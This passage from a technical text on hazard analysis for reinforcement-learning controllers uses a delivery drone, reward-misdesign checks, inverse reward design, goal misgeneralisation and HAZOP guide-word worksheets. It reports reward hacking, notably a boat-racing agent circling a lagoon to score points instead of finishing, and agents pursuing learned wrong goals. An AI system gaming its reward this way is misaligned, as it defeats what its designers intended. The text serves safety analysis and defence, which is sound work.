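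### An illustrative reward for the drone

The reward below is invented to show the method and is not the one Senczyszyn and colleagues used for their delivery drone. Each flight has a 120-second time limit.

| Term | Intent | Behaviour that scores well and violates the intent |
|---|---|---|
| +100 when the package lands within 0.5 m of the target | The customer receives an undamaged package | Dropping the package from a height |
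| −1 per second | Deliveries take no longer than necessary | Flying at top speed past people |
| +0.2 per metre flown towards the target | The policy gets useful feedback early in training | Flying back and forth before delivering |
| −200 for a collision, which ends the flight | The drone hurts nobody and breaks nothing | Passing 1 cm from a branch at 15 m/s |

The drone can raise its score by flying back and forth. If it flies at 15 m/s and spends half its time flying towards the target, it earns an average of 1.5 points a second for progress and loses 1 point a second for time. If turning round takes no time, 90 seconds of this adds 45 points. Deducting 0.2 points for each metre flown away from the target fixes this, because the progress points from any loop then add up to zero.

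In the fourth step, the team would find that only the collision term covers injury, property damage and damage to the drone. That term applies the same penalty for hitting a child as for clipping a twig. No term covers the minimum separation of 0.25 m, so near misses carry no penalty.

Even where a term exists, its weight can be wrong. Suppose the team has corrected the progress term and the target is 300 m away. A shortcut through dense trees takes 30 seconds but ends in a collision on 4% of flights, on average halfway along. A detour takes 50 seconds and never causes a collision. Without discounting, the scores are:

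| Flight | Delivery | Progress | Time | Collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, successful | 100 | 60 | −30 | 0 | 130 |
| Shortcut, collision | 0 | 30 | −15 | −200 | −185 |
| Detour | 100 | 60 | −50 | 0 | 110 |

The shortcut's expected score is 0.96 × 130 − 0.04 × 185 = 117.4, which is 7.4 points higher than the detour's. It would remain higher until the collision rate reached 20/315, or about one flight in 16. Under this reward, saving 20 seconds per delivery therefore makes up for a crash about every 16 flights, which nobody on the team is likely to have intended. For the detour to score higher whenever the shortcut crashes more than once in 10,000 flights, the collision penalty would have to be about 200,000.

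### Eight sanity checks

*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) presents eight checks for faults of this kind. The researchers applied the checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They studied 10 of the rewards closely, writing to the papers' authors for missing details. A reward that fails any of the first five checks is flawed, while failing any of the last three is a warning sign.

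| Check | What the analyst looks for | Result for the driving rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | Terms that reward a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping |
| 2. Preference order | A worse trip that scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Risk tolerance | A crash rate that people would reject but the reward favours over staying parked | 9 of 9 were too tolerant |
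| 4. Learnable loopholes | Undesirable behaviour that the reward encourages | No catastrophic cases; one paper reported a mild one |
| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but have no term | 10 of 10 lacked at least one |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same outcome | No count given |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Weights tuned until the policy looked right | 8 of the 8 teams that described their process |
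| 8. Incomplete description | Missing reward terms, discount factor, ending conditions or time step | 9 of 10 papers |

Reward shaping adds rewards for behaviour that developers expect to help, usually to speed up learning. Published examples include rewards for staying near the centre of the lane and penalties for changing lanes. A lane-change penalty could discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policies unchanged, but none of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping discussed such a guarantee.

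For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for total damage to the car. By their estimate, crashing halfway along a 1 km route earns 501 points, while staying parked earns none.

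### The crash rate a reward implies

Two of the nine rewards ranked the parked car above the crash, but a correct ranking does not show how much risk a reward allows. To measure this, Knox and colleagues look for the probability of success, $p$, at which setting off and staying parked have the same expected return. If $G$ is the total reward for a trip,

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

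One of the two rewards was for crossing intersections. It gives −0.01 for every 0.2-second time step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. The researchers assume a 20 m crossing that takes 4 seconds, with a time limit of 20 seconds. A successful crossing then scores 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8, a crash halfway scores −10.1, and staying parked until time runs out scores −1. Solving for $p$ gives

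$$p = \frac{-1 - (-10.1)}{0.8 - (-10.1)} \approx 0.835$$

Under this reward, driving scores higher than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one crossing in six, or once every 0.11 km. This threshold depends heavily on the time limit. The original experiments allowed 60 seconds at intersections where the view was blocked. If a crossing still took 4 seconds, staying parked would score −3, and driving would score higher even with a crash on one crossing in three.

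None of the nine rewards required a car to drive as safely as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, based on the researchers' rough estimate of how often such drivers crash. Even the strictest reward would favour driving with a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where road safety does not matter. The human figures also leave out crashes that nobody reported to the police, though the undercount would have to be enormous to explain the gap. The comparison uses the crash rate at which driving stops being worthwhile under each reward. It does not predict how often the trained cars would crash, because a safer policy would still score higher.

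The drone's reward has the same problem. A collision on the shortcut correctly scores worse (−185) than staying on the pad for 120 seconds (−120). But flying the shortcut scores higher on average than staying on the pad if just 21% of flights succeed.

An obvious remedy is a much larger collision penalty. The usual objection is that a beginner policy crashes so often that it would learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest starting from a reasonably good policy or gradually raising the penalty to its full value during training. They think the final penalty should depend on how much risk people will accept, not on what makes learning easier.

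They also suggest expressing every term in money, which makes the weights easier to debate. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Suppose customers would pay one cent for each second saved, and one drone collision in 10,000 kills someone. A point in the drone's reward is then worth one cent, and the risk of death alone justifies a collision penalty of 116,000 points instead of 200. People can reasonably dispute both assumptions, but they are explicitly about deliveries and injuries, unlike a bare weight of −200.

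### Loopholes and the boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the standard example of a loophole. OpenAI researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course, but not for progress around it. They assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent circled in an isolated lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

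Researchers use the terms reward hacking and specification gaming for behaviour that scores well under the written reward but defeats its purpose. An analyst following the four steps would probably have noticed that no term rewarded finishing. Predicting the behaviour in the lagoon would have been much harder, because it depended on where the targets were and how quickly they reappeared.

When testing reveals odd behaviour, Knox and colleagues recommend using the reward to score both that trajectory and a version with the smallest change that removes the oddity. If the worse version scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. They found no blatant loopholes in the driving rewards, perhaps because the rewards had been tuned by trial and error. A team that sees its car drive in circles will change the reward and train again. This process removes the faults people happen to see, but it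 can also fit the reward to the settings they observed, with unknown effects elsewhere.

All the checks except the one for trial-and-error design also apply to rewards learned from human preferences or demonstrations. A learned reward can still overfit in much the same way as a reward designed by trial and error.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence about what its designer wanted rather than a definition of it. Designers choose a reward because it produces good behaviour in the situations they have in mind, so it may contain a lot of information about what they want in those situations and almost none about what they want in others.

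Their method uses Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior probability for each possibility and updates it in the light of evidence. They describe a trajectory by a list of features $\phi$, such as the number of steps on grass, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights the designer wrote, $w^*$ the weights that would capture what the designer wanted, and $\tilde{M}$ the training environment. The inference has three stages:

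1. Work out how a controller would behave in $\tilde{M}$ under the written weights, and record the average features of that behaviour, $\tilde{\phi}$.
2. Assume that designers are more likely to write weights that lead to behaviour they would like:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde{\phi}\right)$$

3. Reverse this with Bayes' rule to find how probable each candidate $w$ is, given what the designer wrote:

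$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde{\phi}\right)}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\,P(w)$$

The number $\beta$ is higher for a more reliable designer, and $P(w)$ is the prior probability. The divisor $\tilde{Z}(w)$ sums the same exponential term over every reward the designer could have written. The researchers approximate this sum because computing it exactly is hard, as each reward requires solving a separate planning problem.

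To illustrate the inference, suppose the drone's written reward has no term for footpaths, and the analyst thinks the designer is equally likely to be indifferent to them or to want the drone to avoid them. The designer could have written a reward with or without a footpath penalty.

If the training map contains no footpaths, both rewards produce the same flights. The designer had no reason to prefer either, so the probability that the designer wants to avoid footpaths stays at 50%. If the map has a footpath and the written reward sends the drone over it, an indifferent designer would value that flight at 90 and a detour at 88, while a designer who wants to avoid footpaths would value them at 70 and 88. With $\beta = 0.1$, the indifferent designer has a 55% chance of leaving the penalty out, and the designer who wants to avoid footpaths has a 14% chance. The probability that the designer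 wants to avoid footpaths therefore falls to 0.14 / (0.55 + 0.14), or about 21%, but only because the designer had a chance to see the effect of leaving the penalty out.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid on which a simulated robot travels to a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten to penalise. The robot drew sample rewards from the inferred distribution and chose a path that did well under the worst of them. The lava weight could have been anything, so some samples penalised lava and the robot avoided it.

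In one version of the test, two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain during training but different readings for lava, which one of them registered as the target. A robot that followed the written reward literally could head for the lava, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors registered. In two harder versions, the robot had no direct indicator of terrain and received 50 numbers for each cell. The method again reduced the share of runs that touched lava. But all the robots did much worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and target, because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as the target.

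These tests are small and use simulated designers, whose mistakes follow the pattern the method assumes. The method also requires a planning problem simple enough to solve repeatedly, and a set of candidate rewards that includes one close to the correct reward. Its caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava.

A team can apply the idea without running the algorithm by checking whether each feature of the operating envelope varied enough during training to change which behaviour scored best. If the drone never encountered a footpath, a power line or another aircraft in the simulator, the reward does not indicate how the developers want it to behave near one, so the team has to ask them.

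### Policies that learn a different goal

A policy can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied policies that keep their skills in new conditions but behave as if they had a different goal. Their main experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave the only reward, 10 points, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. It had learned to go right, which in training had earned the same reward as going to the coin.

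An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so raw success rates can be misleading. In a replication described in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the baseline agent's 55.50%. Being better at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference.

Misgeneralisation and reward hacking can look alike from outside, but Langosco and colleagues give a way to tell them apart by scoring the unwanted behaviour under the written reward. The boat in the lagoon scores highly, so its reward needs fixing. The agent that runs past the coin scores badly, so the reward is right and the fault lies in what the agent learned. An incompetent agent can also score badly, so the analyst has to check that the behaviour is still skilful.

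The most useful response is to look for features that always occurred together in training and then test the policy with them apart. In another of these experiments, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had mostly learned the colour. If the delivery drone's target in training was always an orange mat at the far edge of the forest, the team could move the mat into the middle and put an orange tent at the edge.

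Inspecting the critic network is a poor substitute for this test. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent passed through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Although the two networks were trained together on one reward, the critic had learned to value the wall instead of the coin, while the policy had learned to move right.

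Developers can also separate the features during training. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a further replication in which an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to find them anywhere. Mazes required more variation. When Langosco and colleagues varied the position of a piece of cheese within one corner, the agent continued to rely on location until that region was quite large.

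*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why a few training levels that distinguish the right goal from a wrong one may not be enough to make a policy follow the right goal. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in 1% of training levels. A policy that follows the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 0.01 from its average score, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can produce that policy. In the paper's experiments with small mazes, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to distinguish the goals in two of the three environments, and about 1% in the third.

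One proposal is to train for the worst level instead of the average one. While the policy learns, a second program selects levels where the policy has high regret, meaning it earns much less reward than the best policy would. A policy that pursues some other goal instead of the true one has high regret on levels where the two goals differ, so those levels come up more often in training. In theory, if a policy's maximum regret is within a small margin of the lowest achievable, its score is within that margin of the best score on any mix of the available levels.

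The results depended on how well the program could estimate regret. The strongest version worked in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, but it calculated the best possible score by solving each maze exactly. When it used estimates based on the agent's own attempts instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex environment. A drone team would also have to rely on estimates.

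The approach also assumes that the reward is right in the rare levels where the goals differ. Those are often situations the designer never considered, so the team should repeat the reward checks on each of these levels before adding it to training.

### Recording the intent

Much of this analysis depends on knowing what the developers intended, and they may have since left or forgotten. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) proposed a document for recording those intentions. They argue that the risks of reinforcement learning arise when designers specify the task, so checking the finished system's outputs comes too late to be the only safeguard. They want regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups to be able to examine the reports.

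*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) sets out the format, which has six sections covering system details, the intent of the optimisation, the institutions and people affected, the implementation, the evaluation and the plans for maintenance. In the intent section, developers state the goal in words and list the metrics in the reward, any metrics they monitor but leave out of the reward, and known cases of reward hacking in the same field. In the implementation section, they explain how they scaled the reward terms against each other, which is where the drone's collision penalty went wrong. They record later revisions and the reasons for them in a changelog, including any change to the reward that might make an earlier hazard analysis out of date.

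Part of a report for the drone might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Deliver packages through forest without injuring anyone or damaging property |
| Metrics in the reward | Delivery, time, progress, collisions |
| Metrics monitored outside the reward | Smallest clearance on each flight; seconds spent above footpaths |
| Known failure modes | Back-and-forth flight for progress points; risky shortcuts when the collision penalty is low |
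| How the team set the weights | Collision penalty derived from the highest acceptable crash rate |
| Conditions absent from training | Footpaths, power lines, other aircraft |
| Triggers for an update | Clearance below 0.25 m; a new type of terrain; any change to a weight |

Inverse reward design prompted the row on absent conditions, which is an addition to the standard format. Gilbert and colleagues illustrate their version with reports on a chatbot, a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic controller. They worked with the designers of the chatbot, Meta's BlenderBot 3, and the exercise raised questions such as which outputs would make the company take it offline and who could veto its operation. These examples show that the format suits very different systems, but they do not measure whether teams that write reports find more hazards. A team could also complete the whole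 report after training, when it is easy to claim that whatever the policy does was intended. Writing down the goal and the acceptable crash rate before the first training run makes that harder, and the changelog would show any later changes to them.

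## Applying guide words to the controller's behaviour

Even a well-checked reward does not determine what the trained policy will do. A HAZOP team can use guide words to search the policy's behaviour for hazards, but it applies them to one node at a time, and the drone's policy has no internal parts with separate purposes to serve as nodes. The team has to base its nodes on what it can observe from outside, such as the phases of the mission, the interfaces with the hardware, the drone's functions, or its encounters with people.

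### Choosing nodes from outside

Mission phases are the easiest nodes to agree on. The delivery drone takes off, crosses open airspace, flies through forest and delivers its package, and each phase has its own speeds and obstacles. But one policy flies the whole mission, and a hazard can begin in one phase and appear in the next. A drone that enters the forest at 15 m/s is already in danger, although the same speed was harmless a second earlier. To catch such hazards, the team has to treat the three transitions between phases as nodes too.

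The interfaces are the points where sensor readings enter the policy and motor commands leave it. Engineers can record exact values there, which works well for the inputs but badly for the outputs, because a single motor command is neither right nor wrong by itself. If the policy updates four motors 50 times a second, a two-second swerve consists of 400 commands.

Guide words work best on functions such as "keep clear of obstacles" and "hold altitude", because they produce deviations that everyone in the room can picture. However, the network is not divided into these functions, so retraining the policy to avoid thin branches may also change how it holds altitude, and a worksheet divided by function does not show this. A list of functions that the developers want also has no row for behaviour that nobody asked for.

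Studying encounters with people, such as a customer reaching for the package or an operator taking over the controls, reveals misunderstandings that an analysis of the machine would miss. However, the team has to guess how people will behave and learns little about the parts of the flight where nobody is present.

Applying the 11 standard guide words to five attributes at each of seven nodes (four phases and three transitions) produces 385 prompts. At five minutes per prompt, that takes about 32 hours of meetings. A sensible compromise is to use functions for the main study, examine each function in the phase where it matters most, and hold shorter sessions on the sensor inputs and on people.

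### HAZOP-UML

*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) takes the nodes from diagrams of what people and a robot do together. It uses three types of diagram from the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams for describing software and other systems. A use case describes a task and the conditions that must hold before, during and after it. A sequence diagram shows the messages that pass between person and robot, including physical ones such as a push on a handle. A state machine shows the robot's operating modes and what makes it switch between them.

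| Part of the model | Attributes | Guide words |
|---|---|---|
| Use case | Conditions before, during and after the task | No, other than, as well as, part of, early, late |
| Message | Order, timing, sender and receiver, condition for sending, contents | All 11 standard words, though not for every attribute |
| State machine | Destination, transition, event, condition, action | No, never, other than, as well as, part of, early, late, more, less |

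Guiochet recommends drawing the robot as a single object in sequence diagrams, without its internal parts. A team can therefore draw use cases and sequence diagrams for a learned controller as easily as for a hand-written one. State machines are less useful, because a neural policy has no explicit modes unless engineers add separate mode-switching software.

The study included MIRAS, a robotic walker that helps elderly patients stand up, walk and sit down. The standing-up task has nine conditions, so applying six guide words to each gives 54 possible deviations. One condition is that the robot is in front of the patient. Applying "no" to this condition means that the robot is in the wrong place when the patient tries to stand, and the patient may fall. Another condition is that the battery has enough charge to help the patient up and down again. Applying "no" here means that the robot stops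 halfway, and the analyst recommended calculating the worst-case power consumption in advance.

Guiochet reports results from three projects. The figures below combine use cases and sequence diagrams.

| | PHRIENDS | MIRAS | SAPHARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Mobile arm for factories | Robotic walker | Mobile arm that carries boxes of parts |
| Deviations considered | 1,694 | 993 | 2,520 |
| Deviations with a useful interpretation | 768 | 297 | 152 |
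| Deviations that led to a recommendation | 394 | 157 | 86 |
| Hazards | 21 | 16 | 28 |

Each study took one analyst less than half a month, and a colleague and experts on the robot then reviewed it. The share of deviations with a useful interpretation ranged from 6% in SAPHARI to 45% in PHRIENDS. Each project had a different analyst, so the difference may be due to the analysts as much as the robots.

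For MIRAS, a safety analyst and robotics experts also carried out a preliminary hazard analysis, a simpler method used at the start of a project. It found six of the 16 hazards. HAZOP-UML found those six and ten others, including that the robot could get in the way of medical staff during an emergency. Analysing the state machine added 215 deviations but no new hazards. The comparison is good evidence that HAZOP-UML finds more hazards than preliminary hazard analysis, but it doesn't show that HAZOP-UML finds most of the hazards that exist, because a hazard that both methods missed would appear in neither list.

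The diagrams do not describe the environment, a weakness that matters more for learned controllers. Guiochet gives the example of a scenario that might produce different deviations in bright and dim light. A team could partly fix this by adding a condition to every use case, such as "the light, weather and terrain resemble those in training". Applying the guide word "other than" to that condition would lead the team to consider, for example, a drone that carries on as normal in fog that its training did not include.

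### Guide words for perception

Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, adapted the guide words for cars that use cameras and machine learning to build a "world model", an internal description of the road and the objects on it. Their guide words describe ways the world model can differ from the real scene. They gave a reason for each standard word they kept or dropped and for each word they added.

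| Guide word | Decision | Meaning or reason |
|---|---|---|
| No | Keep | The system misses a relevant object |
| More, less | Keep | It reports several objects too many, perhaps because of reflections in a glass building, or several too few |
| As well as, part of | Keep | It reports one object that is not there, or misses one that is; both overlap with "more" and "less" |
| Reverse | Keep with a new meaning | A value has the wrong sign, so an approaching pedestrian seems to walk away |
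| Other than | Keep | It puts an object in the wrong class, as when a Tesla took the moon for an amber traffic light |
| Early, late | Keep | It identifies an object too soon or too late for safe behaviour |
| Before, after | Drop | The contents of the world model matter, not the order in which objects entered it |
| Intermittent | Add | An object appears and disappears, or keeps changing class |

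The guide words "late" and "intermittent" both describe the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Uber's test car was late in identifying Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, doing so only 1.2 seconds before hitting her. Its classification of her was also intermittent, changing repeatedly in the seconds before that. Each change made the software discard the record of her movement, so at one point it predicted that she would travel along the turning lanes instead of across the road. Applying guide words to the classifier would have revealed the changes of class, but the team would also have needed to know how the rest of the software responded to each change.

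Molloy and McDermid therefore fix a driving scenario before applying any guide words. If a car overestimates how sharply the road ahead bends, it slows down more than it needs to. On a motorway another car may then cut into the gap, while on a smaller road frustrated drivers may overtake. They suspect that with experience they will be able to shorten their list of guide words, possibly to false positives and false negatives. They illustrate the method with real incidents and partial worksheets, but do not compare its results with those of another list.

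Their method examines the point after the system interprets the scene and before it selects an action. The drone's end-to-end policy has no such point, and it produces no list of trees that an engineer could compare with the forest. A team can apply the perception guide words to the LiDAR readings, but the policy may receive perfect readings and still fail to respond to a branch.

### Perception, planning and action

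Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues, in *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, studied a driverless vehicle that protects road workers on the hard shoulder from crashes. They used a different set of words for each stage of driving, which Hawkins lists as follows:

| Stage | Guide words |
|---|---|
| Perception | No, non-existent, erroneous, too large, too small |
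| Planning | Not relevant, relevant but not selected, conflicting, physically not possible |
| Action | Absent, wrong, unattended, too large, too small |

The planning words are the most useful addition for a learned controller, because an analyst can apply two of them without knowing what the controller should have done. The analyst can recognise conflicting commands by comparing them with each other, and an impossible command by checking it against the laws of physics. If the drone's policy commands a turn tighter than the motors can produce, the analyst can tell that something is wrong without knowing the correct turn.

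Bagschik and colleagues combined the guide words with descriptions of the scene, because steering or accelerating is hazardous only in some circumstances. *Safety Analysis based on Systems Theory*, a later presentation, reports 108 scenes, even though most scene properties had only two possible values. Applying the five action words to a single function in every scene would take 540 prompts. Hawkins considers the right level of detail for such scenes an open problem.

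### The lane-centring study

In a conventional modular system, a team can use the functions of the separate components as nodes. In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) analysed a generic system that keeps a car in its lane. They listed 24 functions, such as detecting the left lane marking and calculating the steering torque needed to return to the intended path. They applied seven guide words to each function: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, intermittent, incorrect direction, not requested, and locked function. For example, applying "locked function" to the torque calculation gives a system that calculates the same torque wherever the car is in the lane.

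Applying seven guide words to 24 functions gives 168 prompts. Some prompts had no sensible meaning and others had several, so the analysis identified 153 malfunctions. Of these, 113 could lead to at least one of five hazards: too little steering correction, too much steering correction, unexpected loss of lane centring, a poor handover between driver and system, and interference with other vehicle systems.

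The worksheets in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System Appendices* (2018), from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, show how much these totals depend on judgement. They list failing to switch off when the driver asks as a hazard, but mark "stuck in activated mode" as "not hazardous". They treat failing to activate as harmless, but being stuck in deactivated mode as hazardous. The two entries in each pair describe almost the same behaviour. The analysts may have had different circumstances in mind, but the rows do not record them. Becker and colleagues warn that the number of malfunctions depends on how analysts define the functions and interpret the guide words.

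Hawkins points out that this study deals more with faulty components than with the behaviour of the car. For a learned system, the most serious omission is the case where the car leaves its lane although nothing has broken. The study excludes perception failures and poor lighting unless the electronics are at fault. It therefore does not cover a learned lane detector that misses worn markings at dusk on working hardware, although this is an ordinary way for such a detector to fail. Becker and colleagues say that such hazards need further analysis. The regulator published a separate study two years later, *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (2020).

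The rows also leave out speed, traffic and the shape of the road. If the torque is too low, the driver has several seconds to react on an empty, straight road but may have almost none on a bend beside a lorry. The researchers consider driving situations later, when they rate the risk, but only for the five hazards, not for each of the 113 malfunctions. Each row changes one function at a time, so the worksheet cannot show that a slightly late detection and a slightly weak correction might together take the car out of its lane.

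### A worksheet for the drone

The node in the worksheet below is "keep clear of obstacles" in the forest. The entries are illustrative and do not come from a published study. The drone flies at 8 m/s and can brake at 10 m/s², so it needs 3.2 m to stop, or 3.45 m with the 0.25 m safety margin.

The last column rates how well each guide word carries over from conventional HAZOP. "Clear" means the word has an obvious meaning and analysts can use the reference to determine whether the deviation occurred. "Partly" means the meaning is obvious but the limit is debatable. "Vague" means two analysts could easily disagree about what counts as a deviation.

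The first attribute is the observation that the policy receives.

| Guide word | Deviation | Reference | Consequence | Follow-up test | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | A tree is missing from the LiDAR data | True position in the simulator | Drone flies into the tree (H-1) | Delete one tree's returns for 0.1 to 1 second | Clear |
| More | Distances read too long | True distance | Drone turns too late | Add 5%, 10% and 20% to every distance | Clear |
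| Less | Distances read too short | True distance | Drone swerves towards another tree | Subtract the same amounts | Clear |
| As well as | Rain or insects look like an obstacle | True positions | Drone brakes or swerves for nothing | Insert false returns | Clear |
| Part of | The trunk shows up but a thin branch does not | True positions | A rotor strikes the branch | Hide objects less than 2 cm wide | Clear |
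| Reverse | Left and right change places | True positions | Drone turns into the tree | Mirror the LiDAR data | Clear |
| Late | Readings arrive 50 milliseconds old | Time stamps | The tree is 0.4 m closer than it seems | Add delays of 10 to 200 milliseconds | Clear |
| Before, after | Two readings arrive in the wrong order | Time stamps | The tree seems to jump away | Swap successive readings | Clear |
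| Other than | The forest is unlike any in training | Training data | Unknown | Fly in new types of forest | Vague |

These guide words apply well because the simulator holds the true position of every tree. Only "early" has no use, since a sensor cannot report a tree before detecting it. "Other than" is vague because every forest differs from the training forests in some way, and the phrase does not specify which differences matter.

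Before applying the guide words to actions, the team has to define "no action" and "first reaction". The policy issues a command at every time step, so "no action" can only mean that the drone does not change its speed or course. The policy also has no distinct moment when it starts to avoid a tree, so the team might define the first reaction as the point where the drone has slowed by 1 m/s or moved 0.5 m off its straight path.

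| Attribute and guide word | Deviation | Reference | Consequence | Follow-up test | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size: no | Speed and course stay the same as a tree approaches | Stopping distance | Collision (H-1) | Fly at a single tree from many angles | Clear |
| Size: more | Drone turns harder than it needs to | Skilled pilot; maximum safe tilt | Drone cannot recover (H-3) | Record the tilt during every swerve | Partly |
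| Size: less | Drone turns too gently | 0.25 m clearance | Near miss or collision | Measure clearance in crosswinds | Partly |
| Size: as well as | Drone avoids the tree but also climbs out of the forest | Operating envelope | It meets other aircraft | Record altitude during swerves | Clear |
| Size: part of | Drone turns without slowing | Skilled pilot | No room to avoid a second tree | Place one tree behind another | Partly |
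| Size: reverse | Drone turns towards the tree | Side with more room | Collision | Move the tree to each side of the path | Partly |
| Size: other than | Drone makes some other manoeuvre | Skilled pilot | Unknown | Compare with recordings of pilots | Vague |
| Timing: early | Drone turns long before it needs to | Skilled pilot | It drifts towards other trees | Vary the spacing of the trees | Vague |
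| Timing: late | Drone first reacts less than 3.45 m away | Stopping distance | It cannot stop if the swerve fails | Record the distance at first reaction | Clear |
| Timing: before, after | Drone turns first and slows afterwards | Skilled pilot | A wide turn hits a neighbouring tree | Repeat at several speeds | Partly |

In these rows, the team can usually judge the outcome of a turn but not how large the turn should be. "Reverse" is much less useful here because the drone can often pass on either side. Rows are clear when they have a limit, such as the stopping distance, that holds whatever manoeuvre the policy selects.

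The last two attributes are the goal that the policy pursues and its confidence.

| Attribute and guide word | Deviation | Reference | Consequence | Follow-up test | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: no | Drone hovers in a clearing | Written goal | The package never arrives (H-2) | Run flights to the time limit | Clear |
| Goal: other than | Drone flies to an orange tent instead of the orange delivery mat | Written goal | The package lands on campers | Put the mat and the tent in different places | Partly |
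| Goal: as well as | Drone flies back and forth, then delivers | Written goal | It spends longer among the trees | Compare its path with the shortest safe route | Partly |
| Goal: part of | Drone delivers but passes trees too closely | 0.25 m clearance | Near misses (H-1) | Count breaches on successful flights | Clear |
| Goal: more | Drone takes risks to save time | Acceptable crash rate | Collisions on shortcuts | Offer a shortcut and a detour | Vague |
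| Goal: reverse | Drone heads for trees | Best and worst possible policies | Collision | Calculate the intention-quotient | Vague |
| Confidence: no | The policy has no output that measures confidence | Needs of the backup controller | The backup never takes over | List the policy's outputs | Clear |
| Confidence: more | Confidence stays high before a crash | Success rate in similar conditions | The backup takes over too late | Compare confidence with outcomes | Partly |
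| Confidence: less | Confidence is low on easy flights | Success rate in similar conditions | Needless emergency landings | Compare confidence with outcomes | Partly |
| Confidence: late | Confidence falls only within 3.45 m of a tree | Stopping distance | The backup cannot stop in time | Record the distance when it falls | Partly |
| Confidence: reverse | Confidence is higher in fog than in clear air | Success rate in similar conditions | The backup ignores the riskiest flights | Vary the density of the fog | Partly |

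The confidence rows require a way to measure confidence. A policy trained with proximal policy optimization usually outputs a preferred action and a spread around it, but the spread is there to make the policy try different actions during training. A wide spread does not reliably mean that the drone is somewhere unfamiliar. The guide word "more" probably deserves the most attention, since Molloy and McDermid note that learned models are often overconfident about inputs that were rare in training. Guide words such as "as well as" and "part of" have no agreed meaning for confidence.

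### What the standard words miss

The drone in the orange tent row, like the game-playing agent that ran past the coin, skilfully pursues the wrong goal. The guide word "other than" expresses this fault well enough, but only because the worksheet includes the goal as an attribute. A team that examined only observations, actions and timing would find nothing wrong with a drone that detected every tree, made each turn at the right moment and kept a safe distance on its way to the tent.

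Even when applied to the right attribute, the guide word does not show which other goal the policy might have learned. "Drone pursues another goal" is a possible deviation for every learned controller, so it is useful only with a list of the features that always accompanied the target in training.

Some faults seem to need a new guide word. For example, a drone's policy might alternate between passing a tree on the left and on the right. Each command is reasonable by itself, so comparing single actions with a reference would reveal no deviation, but together the commands fly the drone into the trunk. "Intermittent", which appears in both the perception list and the lane-centring study, would prompt the team to look for this fault.

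"Inconsistent" could be another useful addition, for a policy that responds very differently to two nearly identical scenes, for example by swerving sharply when a tree stands 1 cm further to the left. The team could apply it without knowing the correct response, which the standard guide words require, because it compares the policy's responses with each other. A large change is not always a fault, because at some point the drone has to switch from passing on one side of the tree to the other. The team would have to check whether both responses are safe.

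Other unfamiliar faults are new causes of deviations already covered. Suppose half the pilots in a set of recordings passed a tree on the left and half on the right. A policy trained to minimise its average error may learn to average the two paths and fly straight at the tree. That behaviour is already in the worksheet under "no" change of course, and the test with a single tree would expose it.

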